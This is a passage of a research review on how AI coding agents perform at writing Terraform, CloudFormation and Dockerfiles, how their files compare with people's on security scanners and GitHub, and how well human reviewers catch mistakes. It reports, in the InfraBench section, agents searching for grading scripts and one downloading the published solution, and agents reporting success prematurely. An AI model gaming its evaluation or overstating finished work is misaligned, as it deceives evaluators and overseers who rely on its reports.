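There is also some evidence that retries fix the syntax without bringing the file closer to the request. In *Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited existing files in three formats, then tried again after seeing errors from syntax checkers and a policy scanner. For Terraform, the share of edits that passed the syntax checker rose from 17.5% to 100%. A second model scored how closely each edit matched a reference answer, and that score barely changed, from 2.43 to 2.39. For CloudFormation, syntax passes rose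 from 69% to 99% and the score fell from 2.40 to 2.23. These drops are small and may be noise, and Davidson and colleagues did not deploy any of the files. But the scores should have risen if retries had made the edits much more faithful to the request.

When an agent reports that its template has deployed, the reviewer can stop worrying about bracket errors, made-up settings and missing values. But the agent's report is very weak evidence that the right number of servers is running in the right country. To check that, the reviewer still has to compare the request with the list of resources.

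### Edits, retries and documentation

In *SWE-InfraBench*, Tarasova and colleagues tested models on changes to existing infrastructure, which make up most infrastructure work. One task was to add a new address to a web service and make it accept one type of request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, getting 34% of the edits right at the first attempt, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (29%), DeepSeek R1 (24%) and OpenAI's o3 (23%). The most common failures for every model were syntax errors, mainly from using the wrong properties.

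Retrying without feedback helped a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 41% of the tasks at least once in five separate attempts. Feedback helped much more. Given the full output from the failed tests and one more attempt, the model solved 64%. That figure is probably too high, as Tarasova and colleagues acknowledge, because the test output often contained the exact value the test expected. Developers don't have tests that already contain the answer in ordinary work. When the model saw only basic error messages and the number of tests it had passed, it solved 44%.

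Jouini separated the effect of documentation from that of retries. A tool for looking up Terraform's documentation raised GPT-4o's score from 41.4% to 70.4%. Allowing up to three retries, each with the error from the previous attempt, raised it further to 84.4%. With both aids, GPT-4o did much better than GPT-5.4 did writing from memory. Jouini did not test GPT-5.4 with the same aids, so this study does not show how well it would do as an agent.

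Retries that didn't work quickly rarely worked at all. GPT-4o completed 83% of the tasks within two attempts and used all four on another 16%. This suggests that people supervising an agent should probably step in once it has hit the same error three times.

Permissions were the hardest area. GPT-4o with documentation and retries solved 56% of the tasks about AWS's permission system and 95% of those about its relational databases. Permission rules are structured text embedded in a Terraform file, and other resources depend on them, so there are many ways to get them wrong. Terraform's plan step catches many of these mistakes before they do damage, but a reviewer with limited time should still look at the permissions first.

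The table below puts the main results in order, from the easiest test of success to the hardest.

| What counts as success | Study | Model and year of release | First attempt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Terraform edit passes a syntax checker | Davidson and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 17.5% | 100% |
| A CloudFormation template deploys | Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5, 2024 | 30.2% | 91.6% |
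| A Terraform file plans and passes a hidden policy | Jouini | GPT-4o, 2024 | 41.4% | 84.4% |
| An edit to existing code passes all its tests | Tarasova and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 34% | 64% |
| A template has everything on an engineer's list | Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.7, 2025 | not reported | 31.4% |

The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks, models and kinds of feedback differ from row to row. First-attempt scores follow no clear order, but scores with feedback fall steadily as the test gets closer to checking what the person wanted. That is what one would expect if agents are good at fixing the problems that tools report but lack guidance when tools report nothing.

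### Repairs to running systems

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in this research, but it had agents repair and set up real systems instead of writing files for review. The 12 tasks included restoring power to a server, removing a crashed machine from a database cluster and recovering a damaged storage array. Each agent had full administrator rights, usually 30 minutes, and no human help. Each of the 18 combinations of agent and model attempted every task three times.

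Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly, the most of any model. Grok 4.5 completed 27 and Claude Opus 5 completed 26. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6, also running in Claude Code, completed only 13. These results are impressive given how difficult the tasks were, but even Fable 5 left something undone in more than a fifth of its attempts and never fully completed two of the tasks.

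Gao and colleagues sorted their checks into three groups. Across all the models, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and only 38.9% of those on cleanup. In a typical repair that doesn't last, the agent corrects a network setting on the running machine but does not save it in the configuration, so the fault can return at the next restart.

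The 38.9% cleanup figure comes from just two tasks, so it should not be quoted as the rate at which agents clean up after themselves in general. One task is based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server had a new identity that no longer matched the central registry. Many agents got data flowing again, but only one of 54 attempts cleared the marker showing an open incident. The agents could not see the list of checks, and some operators would forgive them for missing this one. In the other task, agents passed 44% of the cleanup checks, often leaving behind packaging files or wrong limits in a job scheduler.

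The agents tended to stop at the first visible sign of success. In the registry task, some saw the status "approved" and did not check the key, which was still the old one. An agent that stops too early will also report success too early, so a person who reviews the work by reading the agent's summary will make the same mistake.

The scores may be slightly too high because agents in eight of the 18 combinations searched for the grading scripts, and one downloaded the published solution. Gao and colleagues disclosed this and kept the scores. They found no such behaviour in the logs for Fable 5 or Opus 5.

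### Dockerfiles for test environments

Most research on Dockerfiles measures whether an agent can get somebody else's project to run at all. The benchmarks exist because companies that train coding models need thousands of environments for running old software projects and their tests, and they want agents to build them.

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 334 reported problems from 40 projects in nine programming languages. For each problem, the agent has to write a Dockerfile and a test that fails on the faulty code and passes once the known fix is applied. The best of ten models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded on 37.7% of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 35.5% and GPT-5 Mini on 34.1%.

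An attempt fails if either the Dockerfile or the test is bad, so DeepSeek's 62% failure rate is not the share of its Dockerfiles that were broken. Averaged over the models, about 36% of attempts failed because the image would not build. Another 18% had no usable test, and in about 13% the test passed on the faulty code. Results also varied widely by programming language. Agents did best with Go, which has a standard way of listing and installing libraries, and struggled with C++, Java and Rust, which often need particular compilers and system libraries.

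The agents also often failed to recognize their own mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted answers for 47.4% of the tasks but solved only 35.5% of all tasks, so about a quarter of the answers it considered finished were wrong. The software around the model also made a large difference. The models averaged a 30.6% success rate with a program that divided the work among four cooperating agents and retried after failures, but only 8.9% with a simpler program that used one agent and had no automatic retries.

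Specialised training also helps. In *DOCKSMITH*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model on records of agents building Docker environments, which raised its score on the same benchmark from 19.5% to 39.7%. It scored slightly higher than the much larger models that Fu and colleagues tested, but most of its attempts still failed.

*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rates, but it used an easier test, which counts an environment as executable if the image builds and runs. Its system has separate agents for reading the project, planning, writing the Dockerfile and diagnosing failures. Across four models, the system produced executable environments for between 66.7% and 90.7% of 54 projects. Codex and Claude Code, using the same models, did so for between 37.0% and 51.9%. Cheng and colleagues chose older and cheaper models, such as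 GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, so that a strong model would not hide weaknesses in the surrounding software.

Part of this gap probably comes from a difference in effort. The agents were told to write a Dockerfile that would work when built, but were not told to build it themselves. With Claude Opus 4, Claude Code averaged 84 seconds and $0.58 per project, while EnvAgent averaged 43 minutes and $10.50. A developer might close much of the gap by telling Claude Code to build the image and keep fixing the Dockerfile until the image runs.

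An executable environment can also be incomplete. Cheng and colleagues wrote 2,108 checks, such as whether tools are the right versions and whether commands work. With Claude Opus 4, EnvAgent's executable environments earned about 82% of the available points. The lost points could include cases where a missing library makes a test suite silently skip half its tests.

None of these studies measures how well agents write Dockerfiles for production. A test environment should contain compilers, testing tools and a command line, and it doesn't matter much if it is large or runs everything as root. A production image should contain as little as possible and run under an ordinary user account, as Docker recommends. An agent could therefore score 100% on every benchmark here with Dockerfiles that are unsuitable for production.

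### Scores for current agents

These studies don't measure how often the agents people use in December 2026 fail at writing configuration. The newest model they tested on that task is GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. It scored 62.4% with one attempt, no documentation and no access to Terraform. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were tested on repairing running systems, a different job that requires some of the same knowledge.

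This is partly because benchmarks take a long time to build and publish. Tarasova and colleagues, who published in June 2026, tested models from 2025 and earlier. Other recent benchmarks include newer models but test something else. *DeployBench* (2026) has GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro install research software on fresh machines, with Docker forbidden. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) runs Terraform from GPT-5.4 and six other models through security scanners.

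The old scores are a poor guide to newer models because models are improving quickly. In *InfraBench*, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 in the same agent program raised the number of perfect attempts from 13 to 23 out of 36. Errors that a tool reports, such as made-up arguments and missing values, have probably become much rarer in finished files, since better models make fewer of them and agents can fix many of the rest. There is less reason to expect the same improvement in errors that arise because the agent didn't know what the person wanted.

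A team that needs a current figure could measure one on its own files. It could give the agent the original requests for some past changes, then count how many of the resulting files plan and deploy successfully and do what the team wanted. Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which covered six models and 153 tasks, cost about $266 in model use and AWS charges. Most of the team's cost would be an engineer's time to write down what each request required.

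## Whether agents' files are worse than people's

Few studies compare agents' mistakes with those of the engineers they replace, because most benchmarks contain only files written by models. Two studies from 2026 also include people's files. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) found that models' files drew more than three times as many security warnings as people's. Barrak and colleagues found that agents' changes on GitHub introduced wasteful or fragile settings no more often than people's changes in the same projects. These results can both be right, because the studies looked at different files and counted different faults.

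### Security warnings per resource

Shaw's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, has 100 deployment requests, of which 60 are simple and involve a single service, and 40 are complex and combine networks, permissions, data and monitoring. Shaw gave them to 12 model configurations, covering nine models from six companies, two of which Shaw also tested with extra reasoning. The models ranged in age from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each had one attempt at each request, with no tools and an instruction to write production-ready files. They produced 1,196 files in four formats, mostly Terraform. Shaw then ran three policy scanners (Checkov, Trivy and KICS) on these files and on 634 human-written files from three public repositories.

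Each file's score is the number of warnings from all three scanners divided by the number of resources in the file. For example, a file with two servers and one firewall rule that draws six warnings scores 2. Without the division, a model could look safe by writing very few resources. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, drew the fewest warnings only because it wrote almost no usable infrastructure.

Small files have more warnings per resource than large ones, whoever writes them, so dividing by resources is still not enough for a fair comparison. People's files averaged 4.51 warnings per resource when they had a single resource and 1.10 when they had twenty or more. One likely reason is that Terraform users often secure a storage bucket by adding blocks, for example one for encryption and another to prevent public access. Each added block removes a warning and counts as another resource.

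A comparison that ignores size can therefore make the same model look either better or worse than people. Claude Opus 4.6 had a median score of 4.00 on the simple tasks, four times worse than the median of 1.00 for people's files, and 0.68 on the complex tasks, about a third better.

To account for file size, Shaw compared files with similar numbers of resources. For files with one resource, the models' score was 4.9 times the human score. It was 1.8 to 2.4 times the human score for files with two to twenty resources, and 1.4 times for larger files, though that last difference could be due to chance. Averaged across the size groups, each of the 12 configurations had 3.21 to 3.87 times the human score.

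The range is so narrow that switching to another model would apparently make little difference. Shaw suggests the cause is the models' training data, which includes a lot of public code with permissive settings. That may be true, but the human files in the study were also public, and they scored much better. Extra reasoning helped a little, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's score on the simple tasks by 13%, while telling the model to think step by step had no measurable effect.

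Shaw also points out that the gap is widest for the files that reviewers are likely to read least carefully. A reviewer may spend only a few seconds on a five-line file that defines a storage bucket, because it looks obviously fine. This worry is reasonable, but the study did not measure how carefully people read short files.

### Requests for insecure settings

Of the 100 requests, 52 were for something insecure, such as a server with an "open SSH port", which lets anyone on the internet try to log in. If a scanner flags a port that the model was told to open, the warning shows that the model followed instructions, not that it would have opened the port on its own. Another 33 requests were for a protective setting, such as a private bucket, and only 15 described what the infrastructure should do without mentioning security.

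The first version of Shaw's paper wrongly described all the requests as this last kind. Lokesh Chauhan, an independent researcher, found the mistake by checking the published files. Shaw corrected the paper and printed Chauhan's classification of the requests next to the original. The two classifications match on 75 of the 100 requests.

With the insecure requests removed, every configuration still scored worse than people, by a factor of 2.40 to 3.87 under Shaw's classification and 2.48 to 4.21 under Chauhan's. But the study doesn't establish how models behave when nobody mentions security, which is probably the most common situation. It included few such requests, and they gave a ratio of 4.01 under one classification and 2.50 under the other.

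Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, show how much the wording of requests can affect such results. They took 89 insecure patterns from files on GitHub and wrote a request for each that would lead a model to repeat it, for example by asking for passwords protected with SHA1, an outdated algorithm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, produced fully secure files for 7% of the requests. Explicitly asking for secure code raised this to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini.

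The requests were designed to lead the models into mistakes, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. The more useful finding is that 75% of GPT-4o's answers and 56% of Gemini's contained a flaw and no warning about it. An experienced colleague would probably have objected to at least some of these requests. Developers who review files without editing them especially need such objections, because the file matches the request and the mistake is in the request itself.

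### How large the gap really is

Two other weaknesses affect the size of Shaw's ratio. First, the people who wrote the human files were not responding to the 100 requests given to the agents. Many of their files are examples meant for other people to copy, so they may be unusually tidy or bare. Shaw does not claim to know whether this makes the ratio too high or too low.

The second weakness is how resources were counted, which probably makes the models look worse than they are. Shaw's program found an average of 0.90 resources in the models' CloudFormation templates. A valid template contains at least one, so either the program missed some or the templates were broken. Shaw acknowledges that the program undercounted both CloudFormation and Kubernetes resources. It found an average of about seven in people's files in the same formats, so the undercount seems to have affected mainly the models'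 files. Undercounting raises a file's score and moves the file into the smallest size group, where the gap is widest.

Shaw warns against comparing formats for this reason, but the overall ratio mixes them. It is based on 999 of the models' files, but the models wrote only 836 Terraform files, the format that the program counts most reliably. The models' Terraform files averaged 4.60 warnings per resource and people's averaged 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7 before matching for size. The models' files were about ten times as large, and large files tend to score better, so matching would probably widen this gap. Models' files do seem to draw more warnings than people's, but a figure as exact as 3.5 times is hard to defend.

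### Agents' changes on GitHub

Barrak and colleagues collected 349,156 pull requests opened in 49,241 GitHub repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. Each changed files for Terraform or one of four similar tools. The researchers sorted the pull requests into four groups by author. Automation bots are programs such as Dependabot, which mostly propose new versions of libraries. Disclosed agents open pull requests under their own accounts or sign them. Undisclosed agents' pull requests appear under a person's or a bot's name, but their commits carry traces of an agent, such as a line reading "Generated with Claude Code". All other pull requests count as human.

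| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Share merged | Difference from people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | – |
| Undisclosed agents | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Automation bots | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

Agents' pull requests were about four times as long as people's, so reviewers had much more to read. The typical undisclosed agent pull request changed 302 lines in eight files.

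Undisclosed agents had the highest overall merge rate in the table, but they were most active in projects that merge nearly everything. People had 86.2% of their pull requests merged in repositories where undisclosed agents were active, and 75.6% elsewhere. After adjusting for the size of the change, the tool and the month, undisclosed agents were slightly less likely than people in the same repository to have their pull requests merged, and disclosed agents were clearly less likely.

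Merge rates are a poor measure of quality. Three quarters of the unmerged pull requests from disclosed agents, and about half of those from undisclosed agents, have no stated reason for closure. Barrak and colleagues read 60 unmerged agent pull requests, chosen from the kinds of change where agents did worst, and found only four whose closure had anything to do with an agent having written them. Others had gone stale or been replaced by a newer version. A merge is also weak evidence of quality, since many projects merge agents' infrastructure changes without outside review.

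To compare the content of the changes, Barrak and colleagues paired each agent's Terraform pull request with the human one closest to it in time in the same repository, at most 90 days apart. The main analysis used the 2,645 pairs in which both changes affected AWS. A program examined the configuration before and after each change and looked for six faults:

- machines larger than the job seems to need
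- several servers with no automatic scaling
- disks with no rules for their lifecycle
- logs kept for a very long time or forever
- Terraform state with no shared remote store
- too many resources in a single file

Agents introduced at least one of these faults in 10.4% of their changes and people in 10.3%. In 179 pairs only the agent's change introduced a fault, and in 176 only the person's did. The ratio of these two counts is 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.25), so a large difference in either direction is unlikely.

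The evidence is much stronger for some of the six faults than for others. Missing remote storage for Terraform's state made up 73% of the faults that agents introduced. Oversized machines turned up in only six pairs, two on the agents' side and four on the people's, far too few to show whether agents waste money on large servers. Barrak and colleagues confirmed 114 of the 116 detections they checked by hand, but a quarter of those were deliberate, with a reason given in the code or the project, such as a legal duty to keep logs for a year. They did not measure how many faults the program missed.

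The result is less certain for disclosed agents, which introduced faults in 15.1% of their changes, compared with 13.1% for the people they were paired with. With only 351 pairs, the gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real difference. Barrak and colleagues suggest that disclosed agents may work with less supervision from developers. If so, they are the study's closest match to review without editing, though its results for them are the least certain.

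The study also counted agents' work as human when it left no trace of the agent, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Sorting changes by risk

Barrak and colleagues also used their data to suggest which kinds of change a team might hand over to agents. They classed a kind of change as "delegate" if undisclosed agents' merge rate was close to people's and few of the changes looked risky. If the merge rates were similar but the risks were higher, they recommended targeted review. If undisclosed agents' merge rate was clearly lower, they asked for more evidence.

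A change counted as risky if it broadened permissions, might destroy stored data, or introduced one of the six faults. The threshold for targeted review was 15% of agents' changes for either of the first two risks and 5% for the third. The table shows agents' figures, with people's fault rates for comparison. An asterisk marks kinds of change whose labels Barrak and colleagues consider less reliable.

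| Kind of change | Broadens permissions | May destroy data | Introduces a fault (agents / people) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing existing settings | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.9% / 2.7% | Delegate |
| Fixes* | 11.9% | 4.2% | 0.5% / 1.0% | Delegate |
| Formatting* | 0% | 0% | too few | Delegate |
| Creating new infrastructure | 10.5% | 2.5% | 39.4% / 39.8% | Targeted review |
| Extending existing modules | 24.1% | 5.6% | 6.7% / 9.8% | Targeted review |
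| Migrations* | 12.3% | 25.3% | 12.0% / 14.9% | Targeted review |
| Restructuring* | 2.0% | 15.2% | 14.9% / 8.9% | Targeted review |
| Removals* | 1.7% | 27.9% | 3.3% / 1.8% | Targeted review |
| Version upgrades | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0% / 1.4% | More evidence needed |
| Documentation* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% / 0% | More evidence needed |
| Tests* | 0.3% | 0.6% | too few | More evidence needed |

Barrak and colleagues chose these thresholds after seeing the results, and they describe the exercise as exploratory. If they had set the limit for broadened permissions at 10% instead of 15%, settings changes and fixes would both have moved to targeted review, leaving only formatting to delegate.

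The "delegate" label also relies on merge rates, which measure how often maintainers accepted changes, not whether they were right to. About one settings change in thirteen might destroy data. That estimate is shaky because a language model labelled the changes, and Barrak and colleagues' test of its accuracy included only three destructive ones. Still, a team that delegates these changes should keep checking the plan for forced replacements.

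Editing documentation is relatively safe, so the third group's place in the table is probably a measurement artifact. When Barrak and colleagues checked 20 of the unmerged changes labelled as documentation, only seven were about documentation. The upgrades were labelled more accurately, but many had closed because a newer version came out or a program cleared out old pull requests.

For new infrastructure, agents introduced faults in 39.4% of changes and people in 39.8%. Requiring extra checks only for files written by agents would therefore miss problems that are just as common in people's work. Barrak and colleagues recommend an automatic check for remote state on every change, whoever wrote it.

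### Why both results can be right

Shaw tested first drafts from models that could not run checks or look at an existing project. Even the best-known models produced files that passed the validators for their format at most about a third of the time. A coding agent would have had to repair most of the files that failed before they could be deployed. In the GitHub study, agents could run checks, and developers could ask for corrections or discard the work before anyone else saw it. Barrak and colleagues also examined the last version of each pull request, so their figures reflect any repairs made during review.

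The agents on GitHub usually also had older files to imitate. In 95 pairs, both changes introduced a fault, more than three times the 28 expected by chance. Some projects evidently have habits that both agents and people follow. If a project keeps Terraform's state on somebody's laptop, an agent or a new colleague adding a module there will probably do the same. Shaw's models had no project to copy from, so their files depended more on the models' own defaults.

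The two studies also looked for different faults. None of the six faults in the GitHub study concerns open ports, encryption or permissions, which are mainly what Shaw's scanners check. Agents could match people on all six and still leave more firewalls open. Barrak and colleagues' closest measure of security is the rate of changes that broaden permissions, which was 14.2% for undisclosed agents and 9.8% for people. They do not treat this difference as established, because the labels contain errors and many such changes are meant to give someone access.

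Neither study supports the conclusion that models write insecure drafts and human reviewers fix them. Shaw had no reviewers, and Barrak and colleagues did not compare reviewed changes with unreviewed ones or track faults from first draft to merge. To isolate the effect of review, researchers would have to give agents and engineers the same tasks in the same repository, send a random half of the files to reviewers, and count the security faults left in each half. Until someone does this, a team has fairly good evidence that agents' AWS changes are about as likely as its own to contain these six faults, but very little evidence about whether those changes are as secure overall.

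There is no comparison between agents and people for pipeline definitions, so it is unknown whether people would do better. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied 8,031 agent pull requests and found that automated builds succeeded 75.6% of the time when agents had changed a pipeline and 74.9% when they had not. Agents therefore seem to be about as reliable with pipelines as with other files.

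### What a scanner warning proves

Any comparison based on scanners also depends on which scanner the researchers choose. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz had seven models write Terraform for 17 AWS tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. When the request did not mention security, almost nothing passed either Checkov or Trivy. The most detailed version of the request listed the scanners' own rules and the settings needed to satisfy them. With this help, 92.5% of the valid files from Claude Opus 4 passed Trivy, but only 23.1% passed Checkov. (The paper's list of model identifiers suggests that this was really Opus 4.5.)

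These percentages are shares of files, and the two scanners had different standards for passing. A file failed Checkov if it broke a single rule, even a minor one, but could pass Trivy with any number of low-severity warnings. The Checkov rule that files broke most often requires storage buckets to send notifications about events, and the next requires a copy of the data in another region. These rules are sensible for some companies, but a lack of notifications doesn't make a bucket public. The 23.1% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the files were dangerous.

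Detailed instructions didn't help every model, either. GPT-5.4's files passed Trivy 51 times with general security advice but only 24 times with the detailed rules, which led it to write more complicated files. Showing it the scanners' output worked better. Vargas and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the warnings about its files and one chance to revise them, and 61.4% of the valid revised files passed Trivy, compared with 17.7% of the originals.

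Most warnings are about minor problems. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mitsubishi Electric, ran Checkov on Terraform files that 11 models wrote for the tasks in *IaC-Eval*. The files typically broke between five and fifteen rules each, but about three quarters of these failures were in Checkov's two lowest severity classes, and none were critical. Newer models tended to write more resources and so to break more rules in total. GPT-5.1-codex-mini had 13% more failures than the older GPT-4o mini but 27% fewer of high severity, so ranking the two by total failures would be misleading for anyone who cares mainly about serious flaws.

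Severity ratings are not very dependable either. In *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) tested ten scanners on 241 Kubernetes manifests, each with one deliberate fault. One fault was leaving out a setting that stops a program from changing the files in its own container. The scanner Kubesec rated this as informative, while another, kube-score, rated it as critical. For 20 of the 79 kinds of fault, the highest and lowest ratings were at least five points apart on a ten-point scale.

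The scanners also missed many kinds of fault. The best of the ten, KICS, recognised 54% of them, Trivy 53% and Checkov 38%. Shaw used these three scanners, so a Kubernetes file with no warnings in GenIaC-SecBench may still have been unsafe. Anyone choosing a scanner for GitHub's pipelines must trade false alarms against missed faults. In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), zizmor found 59% of the weaknesses, but 77% of its alarms were false. Poutine raised fewer false alarms but found only 11% of the weaknesses.

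If the scanner has read a file correctly, a warning proves that the file breaks a rule, but whether an attacker could get in depends on things outside the file, such as whether another firewall blocks the route and whether there is anything worth stealing. Even specialists find this hard to judge from a description. When Shaw asked three cloud security engineers whether the benchmark's scenarios posed meaningful security decisions, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

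Shaw argues that the scanners' quirks matter less in a comparison because they affect people's files and models' files equally. This holds only if people and models make the same kinds of mistake. Models may mostly forget standard settings, which scanners have rules for, while people also make mistakes that no rule covers, such as leaving a test port open on a server that is supposed to be public. The scanners would then exaggerate the models' disadvantage. They would understate it if models made more of the mistakes that no rule covers, such as building something other than what the developer asked for.

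## How well people judge configuration they did not write

A person who reviews an agent's file without editing it has to judge it from the diff, the plan and the agent's description of its work. Whether the reviewer catches a mistake depends partly on the kind of mistake, because some dangerous changes look like improvements and others do not appear in the diff.

### Three mistakes in one database's files

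Suppose a company keeps customer records in an AWS database that it created without encryption, and its policy scanner objects. One rule of this kind, KICS's *DB Instance Storage Not Encrypted*, has a severity rating of "high" and requires the setting `storage_encrypted` to be true. A developer asks an agent to clear the warning, and the agent adds one line to the Terraform file:

```
  resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
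    engine            = "postgres"
+   storage_encrypted = true
```

The diff looks like a simple security improvement. The plan, with most of its lines left out, would look roughly like this:

```
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
  ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

If someone applies this plan, Terraform will delete the database and create an empty one with encryption turned on. It replaces the database because, according to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources*, customers can encrypt a database only when they create it. To encrypt an existing one safely, an engineer can take a snapshot (a backup copy), make an encrypted copy of the snapshot, and restore a new database from that copy, but the agent's one-line change does none of this.

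A user reported this problem on HashiCorp's forum, in a thread titled *Terraform attempts to destroy existing aws_db_instance when trying to add storage_encrypted*. The user had added the same line to the configuration of a PostgreSQL database and run a plan, which stopped with an error because the file also contained `prevent_destroy`, an optional setting that forbids Terraform to destroy a resource. The setting was a good precaution because another line in the file told AWS to skip the usual final backup on deletion. Someone replied with a link to the part of the source code for Terraform's AWS plugin that forces a replacement when `storage_encrypted` changes.

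A second thread, *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, describes a case where the diff would not have helped. The file already contained the encryption line, but the team had created the database from an unencrypted snapshot, so the file did not match the real database. After someone made a minor, unrelated change, the plan listed one database to destroy and one to create. The user saw this but had trouble working out why.

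Suppose the agent writes the file for a new database and leaves out the backup setting. Whether the company has automated backups then depends on the tool's default, and a retention period of 0 days disables them, according to Ansible's *amazon.aws.rds_instance module* documentation. The diff has no backup line for a reviewer to question. The plan may list the setting among dozens of others, either with its default value or as "known after apply", but few reviewers will stop to check it. Kubernetes manifests have no plan to review, and the equivalent mistake there is to leave out a container's memory limit, which allows one faulty program to use up all the memory on its machine.

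Finally, the agent might let the wrong people connect. For example, it could write a firewall rule that allows connections from `10.20.0.0/16`, a private address range far narrower than the whole internet, and the diff and the plan would both show the range correctly. If that range belongs to the guest Wi-Fi and the staff are on `10.30.0.0/16`, only someone who knows the company's network can tell that the rule is wrong.

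| Mistake | What the diff shows | What the plan shows |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on encryption for an existing database | A security improvement | The database's destruction |
| No backup setting | Nothing | At most, a default among many other settings |
| Access for the wrong network | A plausible address range | The same range |

The encrypted database is the easiest problem for a reviewer to catch, because the danger is written in the plan. Any engineer who reads plans should notice it, even if they don't remember how AWS encryption works. They can catch the missing backups only if they know what a good file contains, and the wrong network only if they know the company's setup.

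Automated reviewers also struggle when they lack local knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment with five Python functions that each broke a convention of their field but were otherwise correct. One called for aircraft maintenance only when a plane had passed both of two limits, although the rule is to act when it passes either. AI reviewers caught between none and all of the bugs, depending on the field and the model. Five functions are too few for the detection rates to mean much, but neither human nor AI reviewers can apply a convention they don't know.

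### How many defects reviewers find

Long before coding agents existed, researchers doubted that code review catches serious bugs. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed code review at Microsoft in 2013. According to Monperrus's summary of their results, most review comments were about style, small improvements and the author's intent. In the 2015 paper that Monperrus relies on, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford thought the main benefits were shared knowledge and code that is easier to maintain. Neither study planted known defects, so neither can provide a detection rate.

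According to Agarwal and colleagues, the older research also found that reviewers have limited attention, and that the size of a change and how it is spread across files affect how many defects they find. Agents' infrastructure pull requests are about four times as long as people's, so reviewers probably miss more defects in them, even if the agents' lines are just as good.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 defects, from duplicated code to errors in logic, in 12 small programs. They avoided obvious ones, such as bugs that crash the program. Then 29 developers, averaging 11 years' programming experience, carried out 72 reviews. They worked alone in some reviews and started from a review by GPT-4 in others. In a third set, they started from a review that listed every planted defect, which the researchers had written but presented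 as an AI's work.

The AI's comments strongly influenced where people looked. Developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had raised and focused mostly on the lines it mentioned, while developers working alone commented on many different parts of the code. Those with GPT-4's help found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. Neither they nor the developers with the complete list saved time, because both groups still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

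GPT-4 is very old as of December 2026, and a current model would presumably flag more of the serious problems. But reviewers may still look only where they are told to look. If an agent's pull request description discusses the firewall in detail, for example, the reviewer may study the firewall and skim the database.

In the largest recent experiment, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code (described in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026). They varied how complex the code was and whether the label named a human or an AI author. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

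Two smaller studies found that labels do have at least a small effect. Tang and colleagues observed 28 students repairing AI-written code, and those who knew it came from an AI put more work into some kinds of checking. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes labelled as a machine's work, though the machine was a repair tool that predates language models.

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they started with less trust in them than in human ones, and 61% required more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19% for a person's. For AI code, respondents also placed less weight on test coverage, and 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for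 human code.

That last habit would help an infrastructure reviewer. Someone who asks "what happens to the records we already have?" is likely to find the problem with the encryption line. But survey answers are weaker evidence than decisions in an experiment, and the developers Singh and colleagues studied did not treat code labelled as AI-written more strictly. Reviewers may intend to look harder but not do it, or they may look harder only in their own projects, where they will have to deal with the consequences.

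In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a much larger study, researchers planted small, realistic bugs in the code that an AI gave to 917 students, and 89.57% of the 2,636 sessions ended in success. That figure doesn't measure how well reviewers detect bugs, because a student can run the code, see that it fails and repair it without ever having noticed the bug by reading. An infrastructure reviewer can't safely try out a change on the company's only customer database.

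None of these experiments used configuration files or gave reviewers a Terraform plan, so they cannot show how many engineers would catch the three mistakes in the database example. Any estimate I made from the general results would be unreliable, and researchers still see a gap in the evidence even for ordinary code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) calls for controlled studies of how AI pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue, their bias towards accepting a machine's work, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. An infrastructure version could give half the reviewers only the diff and the other half both the diff and the plan. That would test the claim that the plan makes infrastructure easier to judge than other code, which is central to the case for human review.

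### Confidence in insecure code

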